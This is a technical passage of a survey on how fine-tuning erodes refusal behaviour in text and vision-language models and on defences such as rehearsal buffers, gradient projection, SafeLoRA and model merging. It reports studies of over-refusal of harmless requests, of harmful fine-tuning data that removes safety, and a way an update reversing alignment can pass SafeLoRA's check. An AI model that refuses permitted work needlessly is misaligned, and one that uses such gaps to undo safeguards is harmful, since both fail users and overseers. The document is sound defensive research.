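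The drop in image understanding comes almost entirely from MME, the set of yes-or-no questions about pictures, where the score fell from 61.2% to 2.01%. Scores on the other two image tests fell by only three to five points. A model that had only become worse at seeing would still get about 50% on MME by guessing, so this one probably refused the questions or stopped giving answers in the expected form.

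Preference training with image examples lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on both typed and image requests with only a small loss of image understanding, but refusals of harmless questions nearly tripled. Training with text-only pairs lowered the ASR by about 24 points on typed requests and by less than 5 on image requests. The two sets of pairs also differed in content, so the missing images may not explain the whole difference. Still, the result agrees with Zong and colleagues' finding that text-only safety data can leave image requests largely unprotected.

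### Refusing harmless pictures

Like Chameleon, a model trained on VLGuard may score well on harmful images because it has learned to refuse any image. Ding and colleagues tested this by giving harmless instructions to Qwen2-VL 7B after it had been further trained on VLGuard. The model refused 17.6% of the instructions without a picture, 32.6% with a relevant picture and 42.2% with a plain white one. A white image contains nothing harmful, so the model had learned to treat the presence of a picture as a reason to refuse.

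InternVL2.5 8B also refused most often with a white image, at 48.7%, but it refused 38.0% of the instructions with no image, so most of its over-refusal wasn't specific to pictures. Before the safety training, both models had responded appropriately to more than 99% of these instructions when shown with their relevant pictures.

Later work reports an even larger side effect. Shayegani and colleagues cite results in which VLGuard training raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's refusal rate on harmless prompts from 21.0% to 95.0%. The figures come from *SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025; published at CVPR 2026), which uses VLGuard as a comparison for a new training method. The test was MOSSBench, a set of harmless requests with pictures that tend to provoke refusals. The 4B version's refusal rate rose even higher, from 27.0% to 98.3%.

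The 8B model's average on five general image tests also fell from 78.0% to 16.9%. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether particular objects appear in a picture, it scored 19.2%, well below what random guessing would give. Rong and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on safety data and to answers that no longer followed the required format. The model normally reasons before it answers, and training on short refusals may have disrupted that reasoning. But formatting can't explain the 95.0%, because the MOSSBench judge was instructed to count any direct attempt to answer as compliance.

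The training data may explain much of the over-refusal in these experiments. Zong and colleagues found that training on VLGuard alone raised refusals of XSTest's harmless questions from 8.8% to 58.4%, while adding 5,000 ordinary examples kept the rate at 19.2%. Ordinary text examples worked about as well as ordinary image examples. Lee, Ding, Rong and their colleagues apparently left out such examples when they used VLGuard in their later training. The 95.0% is therefore good evidence about using VLGuard without ordinary examples, but it doesn't establish that all safety training with images causes so much over-refusal.

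The wording of the safe answers matters too. Ding and colleagues found that VLGuard's refusals mostly began with "I'm sorry", so they replaced the answers to its unsafe examples with short explanations of the danger followed by a safe response. Training on the new answers instead of the originals reduced Qwen2-VL's over-refusal. In tests that paired the same request with different pictures, the share of safe situations in which it responded appropriately rose from 64.4% to 91.2%, but its score in unsafe situations fell from 62.1% to 23.0%.

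Qwen2-VL's original training had taught it some ability to recognize danger, along with a lot of over-refusal. Ding and colleagues argue that the original 62.1% came from refusing most images, not from recognizing danger, but that seems too strong. If a model refused a fixed share of requests regardless of the picture, its safe and unsafe scores would add up to about 100%. Qwen2-VL's added up to 126% with the original answers and 114% with the new ones.

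Shayegani and colleagues kept over-refusal lower by training on far more harmless examples than refusals. They trained each model on 120 to 300 refusals, 1,400 to 2,200 harmless examples and 1,548 examples of ordinary object location. The harmless examples included the model's own correct answers from before the training. One version of Qwen3-VL 8B trained this way refused 24.7% of MOSSBench's harmless requests, up from 15.3%. When they left out all the safety training examples with written answers, including the harmless ones, the rate reached 55.0%. This suggests that harmless examples work best when they cover the same kinds of answer as the test.

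*SafeGRPO* uses reinforcement learning instead of fixed answers. The model writes eight responses to each prompt. In each one, it labels the picture, the text and their combination as safe or unsafe, and then answers or refuses. A properly formatted response earns up to half the reward for correct labels and the other half for the right action, which means answering when the combination is safe and refusing when it isn't. Training then compares each reward r with the others in its group:

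A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less probable. Suppose all eight responses label a harmless prompt correctly, but two refuse. The six helpful responses score 1 and the two refusals score 0.5, so A is about 0.58 for the helpful ones and −1.73 for the refusals. Training therefore directly discourages unnecessary refusals.

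After this training, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking refused 20.0% of MOSSBench's harmless requests, slightly fewer than before, and its average on the general image tests rose to 78.8%. Its safety score on FigStep was 99.6 out of 100, compared with 97.3 after VLGuard training and 84.4 originally. The training data included examples from VLGuard, so training on VLGuard's pictures does not necessarily cause over-refusal. A fairer comparison would also train the VLGuard version on the ordinary examples that Zong and colleagues recommend.

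## Rehearsing safety data during the new training

Rehearsal mixes safety examples into the new training, so the model keeps practicing refusals while it learns something else. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues found that adding a few hundred safety examples, 3% of the data, to the instruction training of Meta's LLaMA made it much safer (*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, 2023). When they added too many, the model began to refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. Because LLaMA had not learned to refuse before this training, the result shows that a few examples can teach refusal but doesn't show whether they can preserve it.

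Two later studies tested ways to preserve safety behavior. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) compared six continual-learning methods on one new task at a time. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained models on three tasks in a row and tested two kinds of rehearsal, separately and together.

### One training step with a safety buffer

Rehearsal starts with a buffer, a fixed set of examples of the old behavior. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used 500, of which 350 were harmful requests paired with refusals and 150 were harmless requests that look harmful, paired with helpful answers. They shuffled the whole buffer into the 5,000 examples of each new task. A batch of 16 examples would contain one or two safety examples on average, and about a fifth of batches would contain none.

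At each step, the training program calculates one loss for the task examples in the batch and another for the safety examples, and adds them. It then moves every trainable weight slightly in the direction that lowers the sum. A change that helps the task but weakens refusals now raises part of the loss, so the step has to compromise. The general formula is

L = CE(task answers) + β × CE(stored safe answers) + α × MSE(stored logits)

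Cross-entropy (CE) is the average of −log p over the tokens of the correct answer, so it is low when the model gives those tokens a high probability. Logits are the raw scores a model gives every token in its vocabulary before converting them to probabilities. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the current model's logits and those the old model produced for the same text.

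| Method | β | α | What the model practices on the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay (ER) | 1 | 0 | Giving the stored safe answers |
| Dark experience replay (DER) | 0 | 1 | Reproducing the old model's logits |
| DER++ | 1 | 1 | Both |

Suppose a model can start its answer to a harmful request with only two words, one that begins a refusal and one that begins compliance. The old model's logits for these words were 2 and 0, which gives refusal a probability of 88%. Training on the new task has moved the logits to 1 and 1, so the probability of refusal has fallen to 50%. The ER loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69, and the DER loss is ((1 − 2)² + (1 − 0)²) / 2 = 1. Minimizing either loss raises the probability of refusal again.

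Once the logits are back at 2 and 0, the DER loss is zero, so DER stops changing them. The ER loss is still −log 0.88 = 0.13 and keeps falling as the probability of refusal approaches 100%, so ER makes the model more likely to refuse than it was before the new training.

DER also needs more storage. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, as in Llama 3, and answers of 200 tokens, a buffer of 500 examples holds nearly 13 billion logits. Instead of storing the logits, developers can recompute them by running the old model during training. If they're training a low-rank adapter (LoRA), they can get the old model back by switching the adapter off.

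### Gradient projection

A-GEM (averaged gradient episodic memory) keeps a buffer too, but uses it only to check each step. The program calculates two slopes, g_new for the loss on the new task and g_safe for the loss on the buffer. If their dot product is zero or positive, a small step that lowers the new loss won't raise the safety loss, and the step goes ahead. If it is negative, the two goals conflict, and the program removes the conflicting part:

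g' = g_new − (g_new · g_safe / ‖g_safe‖²) g_safe

For example, a model with two weights might have g_new = (1, −3) and g_safe = (1, 1). Their dot product is −2 and the squared length of g_safe is 2, so g' = (1, −3) + (1, 1) = (2, −2). Training moves the weights against the slope, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the original step would be (−0.1, 0.3), which lowers the new loss by about 1.0 and raises the safety loss by about 0.2. The projected step is (−0.2, 0.2), which lowers the new loss by only 0.8 but leaves the safety loss unchanged.

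Alssum and colleagues describe A-GEM's projection as a formal guarantee that the loss on the stored examples doesn't increase. The guarantee holds only for very small steps, because the projection ignores curvature, and it doesn't cover requests unlike those in the buffer. A-GEM also has no term that pulls the model back toward safer answers after some damage.

### Learning without forgetting

Sometimes developers no longer have the old data. Li and Hoiem (2016) addressed this problem in *Learning without Forgetting* by training image-recognition networks on new-task data alone while preserving the networks' original abilities. Their method did about as well as joint training on the old and new data.

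Alssum and colleagues adapted the method to language models by penalizing changes in the last hidden state h, the vector from which the model calculates its next token:

L = CE(task answers) + β × ‖h_new − h_old‖²

The program measures the difference only on the new task's prompts, not on safety examples. The method protects refusals only if a model that represents mathematics problems much as before also treats harmful requests much as before. Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments give some reason to expect this, because forgetting increased with the change in outputs on the new task's prompts.

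### Six methods on harmless data

Alssum and colleagues started with Llama 2 7B without Meta's chat training and safety-trained it on 5,000 refusals of harmful requests and 5,000 helpful answers to harmless requests that look harmful. They then used LoRA to teach the model one of three tasks: school mathematics, judging whether movie reviews are positive, or programming in Python. The methods with a buffer received safety examples equal to 5% of the task data, or 250 each for mathematics and reviews and 500 for programming. They averaged the attack success rate (ASR) over three sets of harmful requests, using Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

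| Method | Mathematics: ASR | Mathematics: score | Reviews: ASR | Reviews: score | Programming: ASR | Programming: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Refresh learning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
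| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 90.4% | 9.3% | 14.6% |

Refresh learning replays stored answers. Before each update, it also makes the model partly unlearn what it has learned, with the smallest changes to the weights that matter most for safety. MagMax merges the weights of the safety-trained and task-trained models after training.

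The three methods with a buffer (DER, refresh learning and A-GEM) kept ASR below 2% on every task. They differ by about a point on ASR and by three problems out of 500 on mathematics, so their order matters little. Refresh learning lost eight points on reviews, which is the only large drop.

EWC penalizes changes to the weights it estimates to be important. It protected safety behavior too little during mathematics training, after which ASR was 44.8%. In programming training, it blocked learning, lowering the score from 20.7% to 8.5%. A penalty that ignores interactions between weights may restrict the wrong changes, regardless of its strength.

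Learning without forgetting kept ASR at 2.7% on mathematics without using any safety examples. It also had the lowest mathematics score, so some of its safety may come from having learned less.

An ordinary released chat model would probably forget less than these results suggest, because its developers do much more safety training than the single round on 10,000 examples used here.

### Harmful examples in the new data

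Users of fine-tuning services sometimes upload harmful examples, on purpose or not. When Alssum and colleagues made 10% of the training data harmful, ordinary fine-tuning led to attack success rates of 77% to 87%. DER kept the rates between 1.7% and 5.9%. Mixing in safety examples, as Bianchi and colleagues had done, kept them between 5.8% and 7.2%, so even the simplest form of rehearsal prevented most of the damage. SafeLoRA, which edits the weight update and uses no buffer, left the rates between 24.4% and 72.4%.

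A-GEM did worse on harmful data than on harmless data, with ASRs of 6.8% to 16.6%. Harmful examples train the model to do what the safety examples in the buffer train it not to do, so the gradients from the two sets conflict more often and more strongly. A-GEM can only remove the conflict it measures at each step, while DER and ordinary rehearsal also train the model on the buffer, which moves it back toward safe behavior.

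The figures for learning without forgetting look doubtful at 10% harmful data. The ASRs were 2.7%, 2.1% and 4.3%, the same as with harmless data on all three tasks, and two of the three task scores also match, so one set may be a copy of the other. In the mathematics training, the method's ASR rose to 55.6% with 20% harmful data and 59.9% with 30%, compared with 3.5% and 4.8% for DER. Alssum and colleagues suggest that imitating an old model becomes difficult when the new data differ greatly from the data that model learned from.

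A small buffer of safety examples worked nearly as well as a large one. With 10% harmful data, DER's ASR after mathematics training was 2.3% with 250 examples, 2.4% with 150 and 3.5% with 50 (1% of the task data). DER also reduced ASR on other models, from 83.7% to 7.1% on Mistral 7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% on Gemma 2B, with little or no loss in mathematics performance.

However, over-refusal rose. Models trained with DER on the contaminated data refused 8.9% to 16.1% of harmless requests from three test sets, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.4% to 3.0% with learning without forgetting. Alssum and colleagues think the extra safety data made the model more sensitive to anything that looks risky. DER may instead have preserved over-refusal that the safety-trained model already had. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments make this second explanation more likely.

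### Three tasks in a row

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained two finished chat models, Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct, on code completion, German news summaries and school science questions, in all six orders. For each task, they trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter and merged it into the weights before starting the next task. They measured ASR on 240 plain harmful requests from HarmBench.

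Without rehearsal, every order ended with a higher ASR than the original model's. Averaged over the six orders, it rose from 5.8% to 33.5% on Llama and from 52.1% to 68.7% on Mistral.

The order of the tasks strongly affected the final ASR. Llama finished at 19.6% after training on science questions, then summaries, then code, but at 52.1% after summaries, then code, then science questions. When science questions came first, they raised its ASR to only 10.4%, but the orders that ended with them finished at 47.7% on average. The damage from a task therefore depends on what the model learned before it, and a developer who tests each new dataset separately can badly underestimate the total. More training didn't always increase ASR, and in one order Mistral's fell from 72.9% to 57.9% during the last task.

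Variety among the tasks wasn't necessary either. Three rounds of code completion alone raised ASR by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama.

### Keeping the old behavior or teaching a new one

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then compared the forms of rehearsal over three of the six orders, so the averages without rehearsal differ slightly from those above. They used the same buffer and number of updates for ER, DER and DER++. The table gives over-refusal on XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests chosen because models often refuse them.

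| Model | Training | ASR | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Original model | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Mistral 7B | No rehearsal | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Mistral 7B | ER (stored answers) | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral 7B | DER (stored logits) | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| Mistral 7B | DER++ (both) | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Original model | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
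| Llama 3 8B | No rehearsal | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | ER (stored answers) | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | DER (stored logits) | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | DER++ (both) | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

DER kept both models close to their original behavior, including its faults. Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three-quarters of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard. ER made Mistral far safer than it had ever been, but also made it refuse two-thirds of those harmless requests.

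The reason is clearer once we know that they filled the buffer only with harmful requests that the original model had refused and harmless ones that it had answered. Matching the old logits on such requests gives the model nothing new to learn. Training on the stored answers, which came from a public dataset rather than the model, keeps raising the probability of refusal toward 1, as in the two-word example. The stronger tendency to refuse then spread to harmful requests that Mistral used to answer and to harmless ones.

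DER is the better method if the goal is strict retention, meaning that the model behaves as its backbone did. ER is closer to a second round of safety training. A developer with a well-behaved backbone would want DER, while one whose backbone already answers many harmful requests would want ER or DER++, with some way to limit over-refusal. This distinction also explains why DER looked so good in Alssum and colleagues' experiments, where the starting model had just had safety training and so had safe behavior to preserve.

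DER++ gave the best result on Llama, with a low ASR and much less over-refusal on XSTest than ER. On Mistral it was less safe than ER and reduced over-refusal only slightly. Its average ASR over all six orders was 7.4% on Mistral and 1.1% on Llama, and its final ASR was lower than the original model's in every order. On one other set of harmful requests, though, Llama's ASR after DER++ was 4.7%, slightly above the original 4.1%.

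How much ER over-refuses may depend on β, the weight on the safety loss, which the experiments never varied. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado averaged the task loss and the safety loss separately and gave them equal weight, so each safety example counted several times as much as each task example. A smaller β might have kept much of the safety with fewer needless refusals. In two orders with DER++ on Mistral, raising the share of harmless requests in the buffer from 30% to 50% lowered over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard by 11 to 15 points but raised ASR by 1 to 6 points.

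None of this showed in the task scores. Mistral's final score on code completion was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method, and rehearsal slightly reduced forgetting of the earlier tasks. A developer who checked only the new tasks and ASR would have seen no problem with ER.

The contrast between ER and DER held up across three random seeds for one order. It also appeared in a single run on Gemma 2 9B, where ER raised over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard from 79.0% to 91.6% and DER raised it to 82.4%. In a control run, the buffer examples were in the batches but had no weight in the loss. ASR moved by at most 3.3 points, so the extra updates can't explain the differences. The experiments used only plain requests, so they don't show how any of these models would withstand jailbreak prompts.

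### The refusal direction does not predict safety

Refusal seems to depend heavily on one direction in a model's activations, so a developer might hope to monitor safety by checking that this direction stays the same. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado calculated the direction after each task and measured its cosine similarity to the original model's.

| Mistral 7B | Similarity to the original refusal direction | ASR |
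|---|---|---|
| No rehearsal | 0.737 | 69.6% |
| ER | 0.718 | 1.0% |
| DER | 0.976 | 46.7% |
| DER++ | 0.960 | 7.1% |

The direction turned by about the same amount without rehearsal and with ER, yet the model trained without rehearsal answered most harmful requests and the one trained with ER answered almost none. DER preserved the direction best and left ASR high, as it had been in the original Mistral. DER++ preserved the direction almost as well, but its ASR fell 45 points below the original. Similarity to the original direction therefore doesn't show how safely a model behaves, or even whether its behavior has stayed the same.

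They also removed each model's own refusal direction from its activations and tested the models on 60 harmful requests. In Llama, this eliminated 69% of the original model's refusals and 71% after DER, but only 6% after ER. In Mistral, the figures were 42%, 32% and 19%. Llama after ER had refused all 60 requests before the removal, and its refusals apparently depend very little on the direction they extracted.

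This doesn't prove that refusal has spread over many directions, because they examined one layer in each model and ER may have moved the relevant direction to another layer. Either way, a developer who checked one direction at one layer would have missed the change.

### Which examples to rehearse

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, asked which safety examples help most when a developer can add only a few. They trained Llama 2 7B with LoRA on 20,000 examples from Alpaca and added examples from Bianchi and colleagues' safety dataset. A classifier sorted the safety examples into four types by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it. When they added 50 examples of one type at a time, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most.

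Their behavior-aware sampling therefore selects only refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly across categories of harm. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on SALAD-Bench, a large set of harmful requests that includes jailbreak attempts.

| Safety examples added | Chosen at random | Refusals only, spread over harm categories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
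| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Without any safety examples, the attack success rate (ASR) was about 58%. Careful selection helped most at 100 and 150 examples, where it lowered ASR by about seven points compared with random selection. The number of examples mattered much more. Going from 50 to 250 random examples lowered ASR by 36 points. Over-refusal also rose with the number of examples, so there is some benefit to needing fewer.

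The paper's abstract reports a 41% reduction in harmfulness from 0.05% additional data, but the second figure should be 0.5%, because the reduction matches a result with 100 examples added to 20,000. The main experiment also seems to have started with the version of Llama 2 without safety training, so it measures how quickly a model can learn to refuse. In a smaller test with 100 examples, the method lowered the average harm score of Llama 3 Instruct from 0.83 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 4.

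Pham and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to rewrite the answers to about 3,000 harmful requests as refusals, which cost roughly 70 cents. Training on these refusals gave a lower ASR at every sample size than training on the original dataset's safe answers.

Adding more safety data doesn't always make a model safer. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety examples while fine-tuning three chat models on school mathematics. A small number of examples from the Aegis dataset greatly reduced ASR, but adding more sometimes raised it again. When the examples were safe answers from the BeaverTails dataset, safety got worse as their share grew. The suggested reasons are that the Aegis selection covered too few kinds of risk and that many BeaverTails answers were poor. Pham and colleagues' rewriting may have helped because it replaced such answers.

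A buffer that contains only refusals is also likely to increase over-refusal. Pham and colleagues chose examples for their effect on harm, but the half-and-half buffer on Mistral and the ordinary examples that Zong and colleagues added to VLGuard both show that harmless requests help limit over-refusal. Shayegani and colleagues' mixture addressed both harm and over-refusal by training the model on new refusals of harmful requests and on its own earlier answers to harmless requests that resembled them.

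Developers can also use the old model's own answers more widely. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes further training of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super on a mixture of the model's original post-training data and new answers written by the unmodified model. The original data were available only because Nvidia publishes them. Developers who extend a backbone whose safety data are secret can still generate new answers with it, though these will contain whatever faults the backbone has.

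### Rehearsal while adding a new kind of input

Both main studies used LoRA to fine-tune text models on text tasks, so their results may not apply to a model that is learning to accept images. Image training often changes all the weights, and it lasts much longer.

The closest test is by Lee and colleagues, who mixed VLGuard's safety examples into the image training of their extended Llama 2 Chat. This made the model much safer with images but did little for typed requests, where the attack success rate (ASR) kept rising as the training went on. They attribute this to conflicting goals between the two kinds of training.

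There are simpler explanations. VLGuard was new to the model, and all of its examples include images, so training on it never rehearsed the typed refusals the model had learned as a text model. The safety examples also made up well under 1% of the data, compared with 5% for Alssum and colleagues and 9% for Ruellan and Benavides-Prado. Most of the typed test requests were jailbreak prompts, which may be why Zong and colleagues got much better results with plain ones. Rehearsing the backbone's own text refusals during image training might therefore work much better, but neither group tried it.

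*HazardArena* (2026) tests models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Mixing equal numbers of refusals and safe demonstrations into the fine-tuning of one such model lowered its success at dangerous tasks from 22% to 1% without making it worse at the safe ones. The method was unreliable when the danger depended on fine details of what was being done to whom. The refusals may have taught the model to react to obvious signs of danger rather than to the danger itself.

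When a model gains a new input, the two forms of rehearsal would probably serve different purposes. A text backbone has no meaningful logits for a photograph, so DER can work only on typed requests, where it would help with retention. ER needs only a request and a good answer, so its buffer can include harmful pictures paired with refusals, which would help with transfer. Until a connector is working, learning without forgetting would have the same problem as DER on the new task's prompts.

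Some researchers consider rehearsal impractical. Wang, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonious Parameter Adaptation in Continual Visual Instruction Tuning for Safety-Aligned MLLMs*, found that safety-trained vision-language models became steadily less safe as they learned one image task after another. They rule out repeating the safety training each time because of privacy concerns and the computation required, and adjust the weights after each task instead. Privacy can be an obstacle if the safety data contain users' conversations. The objection about computation seems weaker, since 50 examples were nearly enough for Alssum and colleagues. Wang, Che and colleagues' method also needs a small set of safety examples to decide which weights to restore.

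Very large training runs could need more safety data than a small buffer can supply without heavy repetition. Han and colleagues used about 100 million examples in just the first stage of converting a text model into Tar. Safety data at 5% of that amount would be 5 million examples. With a buffer of 500, each example would be repeated 10,000 times, and the model would probably memorize the stored answers long before training ended.

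## Limiting weight changes, merging models and storing safety separately

Rehearsal has to accompany every new round of training. Other remedies limit which weights the extension can change, correct the weights afterwards, or prepare the backbone in advance. They don't replay safety data during the extension, although most need it at some other stage.

### Freezing the middle layers

When Lee and colleagues extended Llama 2 Chat to images, they also tried freezing layers 6 to 14 of its 32 layers, because these appeared to play a role in refusal. They trained the other layers as before. As a control, they froze layers below or above that range instead.

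| Frozen layers | ASR, typed requests | Refusal of harmless typed questions | ASR, requests with images | Image understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 25.1% | 97.3% | 64.3% |
| 0–5 | 65.3% | 21.3% | 98.4% | 65.1% |
| 6–14 | 41.3% | 27.4% | 91.5% | 65.2% |
| 15–31 | 61.6% | 26.1% | 97.9% | 48.3% |

Freezing layers 6 to 14 lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on typed requests by 17 points without reducing image understanding. Llama 2 Chat's own ASR was 10.4%, so the freeze prevented just over a third of the increase above that rate. The number of frozen weights can't explain the benefit, because freezing the top 17 layers gave no protection and lowered image understanding by 16 points.

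The size of the benefit is less certain. The unfrozen model in this table should match the one in the main experiment, but the main experiment's model had an ASR of 54.4% on typed requests, which would reduce the benefit to 13 points. With Vicuna as the backbone, the same freeze lowered ASR by 11 points, from 58.7% to 47.6%.

A frozen layer keeps its weights, but its input can still change. Layers 0 to 5 were still trained, so the frozen layers received different vectors for the same words, and the retrained layers above them could still turn a refusal into an answer. The small improvement with images is also unsurprising, because Llama 2 Chat had learned to refuse only typed requests and so had no image-based refusals for freezing to preserve.

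### Projecting the update

SafeLoRA corrects a low-rank update after training. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, start from two published versions of the same model, one with alignment training and one without. For each adapted weight matrix, they calculate

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

SafeLoRA uses V, the change that alignment training made to the weights, to define a projection P. P keeps the part of an update ΔW that lies along V's directions and removes the rest. If the cosine similarity between ΔW and PΔW is below a threshold, SafeLoRA replaces ΔW with PΔW.

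Suppose alignment changed a layer's output only along the first of two coordinates. An update that moves the output by (1, 4) becomes (1, 0) after projection, and the similarity between the two is 0.24. With a threshold of 0.35, SafeLoRA would replace the update with its projection. An update of (3, 4) has a similarity of 0.6 to its projection, so SafeLoRA would keep it unchanged.

An update that exactly reverses the alignment training, ΔW = −V, passes the test unchanged because it lies entirely along V's directions and so has a similarity of 1. The formula also fails if V is square and has full rank, because P is then the identity matrix and the projection removes nothing. The matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapted in Llama 2 7B are square.

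In practice, they mostly use a faster substitute, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the overall size of V. It takes about 0.009 seconds per layer to compute, instead of 2.2. C rescales each direction according to how much alignment changed it, so it isn't strictly a projection. If V is small, C shrinks the whole update.

Shrinking the update may explain one of their best results. Training Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples raised its ASR to 95.76%. Correcting every layer brought it back to 3.03%, the original model's rate, and the model scored 6.34 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 6.31 originally. Discarding the update would have had the same effect, so tests in which the model also learned something useful are more informative. The task scores in the table measure overlap with reference summaries (out of 100), except in the last row, which gives MT-Bench scores out of 10.

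| Training data | Model | ASR, ordinary LoRA | ASR, SafeLoRA | Task score, ordinary LoRA | Task score, SafeLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 summaries, 100 harmful examples | Llama 2 7B Chat | 45.45% | 8.79% | 50.66 | 49.79 |
| 1,000 summaries, 100 harmful examples | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 20.61% | 10.30% | 49.37 | 49.04 |
| 1,000 summaries | Llama 2 7B Chat | 9.70% | 3.94% | 49.57 | 50.96 |
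| 1,000 summaries | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 7.27% | 6.97% | 49.04 | 47.64 |
| About 50,000 Alpaca examples | Llama 2 7B Chat | 86.67% | 6.67% | 5.06 | 5.62 |

SafeLoRA removed most of the harm in Llama 2, with little loss in summary quality, by correcting only about 11% of the adapted layers. Llama 3 needed corrections to about 35% and improved less. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to Llama 3's weaker alignment, which makes V less useful.

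They also compared SafeLoRA with rehearsal, which mixes safety examples into the training data. Rehearsal left the ASR at 80% after the Alpaca training, but the comparison is unfair to it because they added only ten safety examples to about 50,000 others. In the training on summaries with harmful examples, the same ten safety examples brought the ASR to 10.30% on Llama 2 and 8.48% on Llama 3, about as low as SafeLoRA did.

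SafeLoRA did much worse than rehearsal when Alssum and colleagues compared them using training data that was 10% harmful. Their mathematics runs would have included about 500 harmful examples, five times as many as Hsu and colleagues used. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in SaLoRA, a related projection method. After harmless fine-tuning, a small Llama model refused 99% of harmful requests with SaLoRA and 95% with ordinary LoRA. When 5% of the data was harmful, SaLoRA lowered the ASR only from 94–96% to 84% on Llama and 88% on Qwen.

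The choice of V may be the underlying problem. Alignment training also teaches a model to hold a conversation and follow instructions, so V mixes those changes with the ones that produce refusals. *CSULoRA* (2026), which refines the same idea, warns that such a difference is only a proxy for safety and may be noisy or incomplete. Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments also suggest this mixing, since removing the directions that safety training had changed most also damaged mathematical ability.

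*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* argues that methods of this kind don't suit reasoning training, which needs longer runs and larger weight changes. The paper doesn't test that claim, but the same objection would apply to training a model to accept images. SafeLoRA could correct only the backbone's own matrices, because new connectors and cross-attention layers have no earlier aligned and unaligned versions to compare.

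### Merging two models

SafeMERGE starts with the same test as SafeLoRA. As *SafeCOMM* (2025), a study of telecom models, explains, it then blends each suspect layer with the matching layer of a model known to be safe, instead of projecting it. Developers can also blend whole models. Lee and colleagues merged two descendants of their extended Llama 2 Chat, one trained further on VLGuard's safety examples and the other on conversations about images:

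θ_merged = 0.4 × θ_safety + 0.6 × θ_image

Each θ is a complete set of weights, and the formula takes a weighted average of each weight across the two models. If a weight is 1.0 in the safety model and 2.0 in the image model, it becomes 1.6 in the merged model. Because both models started from the same weights, the merged model equals that starting point plus 40% of the change from safety training and 60% of the change from image training.

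The merged model's ASR was 0.31% on typed requests and 0.72% on requests with images, about the same as the safety-trained parent's. Its image-understanding score was 61.6%, compared with 42.3% for that parent and 64.3% for the model both were derived from. Two-fifths of the weight change from safety training was apparently enough to keep the refusals. Much of the recovery in image understanding may come from the model answering MME's yes-or-no questions again rather than from better vision.

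The results on Vicuna include over-refusal:

| Vicuna model | ASR, typed requests | ASR, requests with images | Refusal of harmless typed questions | Image understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained further on safety | 1.0% | 1.1% | 92.8% | 39.9% |
| Trained further on image conversations | 57.6% | 93.1% | 24.7% | 61.9% |
| Merged | 0.8% | 1.1% | 31.1% | 49.4% |

The merged Vicuna kept its parent's low ASR while refusing only a third as many harmless questions. No other version of Vicuna in the study combined low ASR and few unnecessary refusals as well. However, the merged model lost 12.5 points of image understanding compared with its image-trained parent, so the small loss on Llama 2 may not be typical.

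Lee and colleagues chose the 0.4 to 0.6 ratio by its scores on the same tests they report, which probably makes the method look a little better than it is. MagMax, the merging method that Alssum and colleagues tested, left higher ASRs than rehearsal did. Merging still requires safety data, because one of the merged models has to be trained on it.

Averaging two models' weights works only if corresponding matrices have the same shape and their rows and columns serve roughly the same functions. Models that share a recent ancestor usually meet both conditions. Lee and colleagues could also merge their safety-trained Llama 2 Chat with an extended Tulu 2, which has the same architecture but different fine-tuning.

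A cross-attention model and a connector model don't match in this way, even if they share a backbone, because the inserted layers have no counterparts to average with. A developer could average the shared backbone matrices and copy the inserted layers unchanged, but those layers learned to work with the backbone as it was before averaging. The merged model would probably need more training, which could erode safety again.

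### Preparing the backbone for later training

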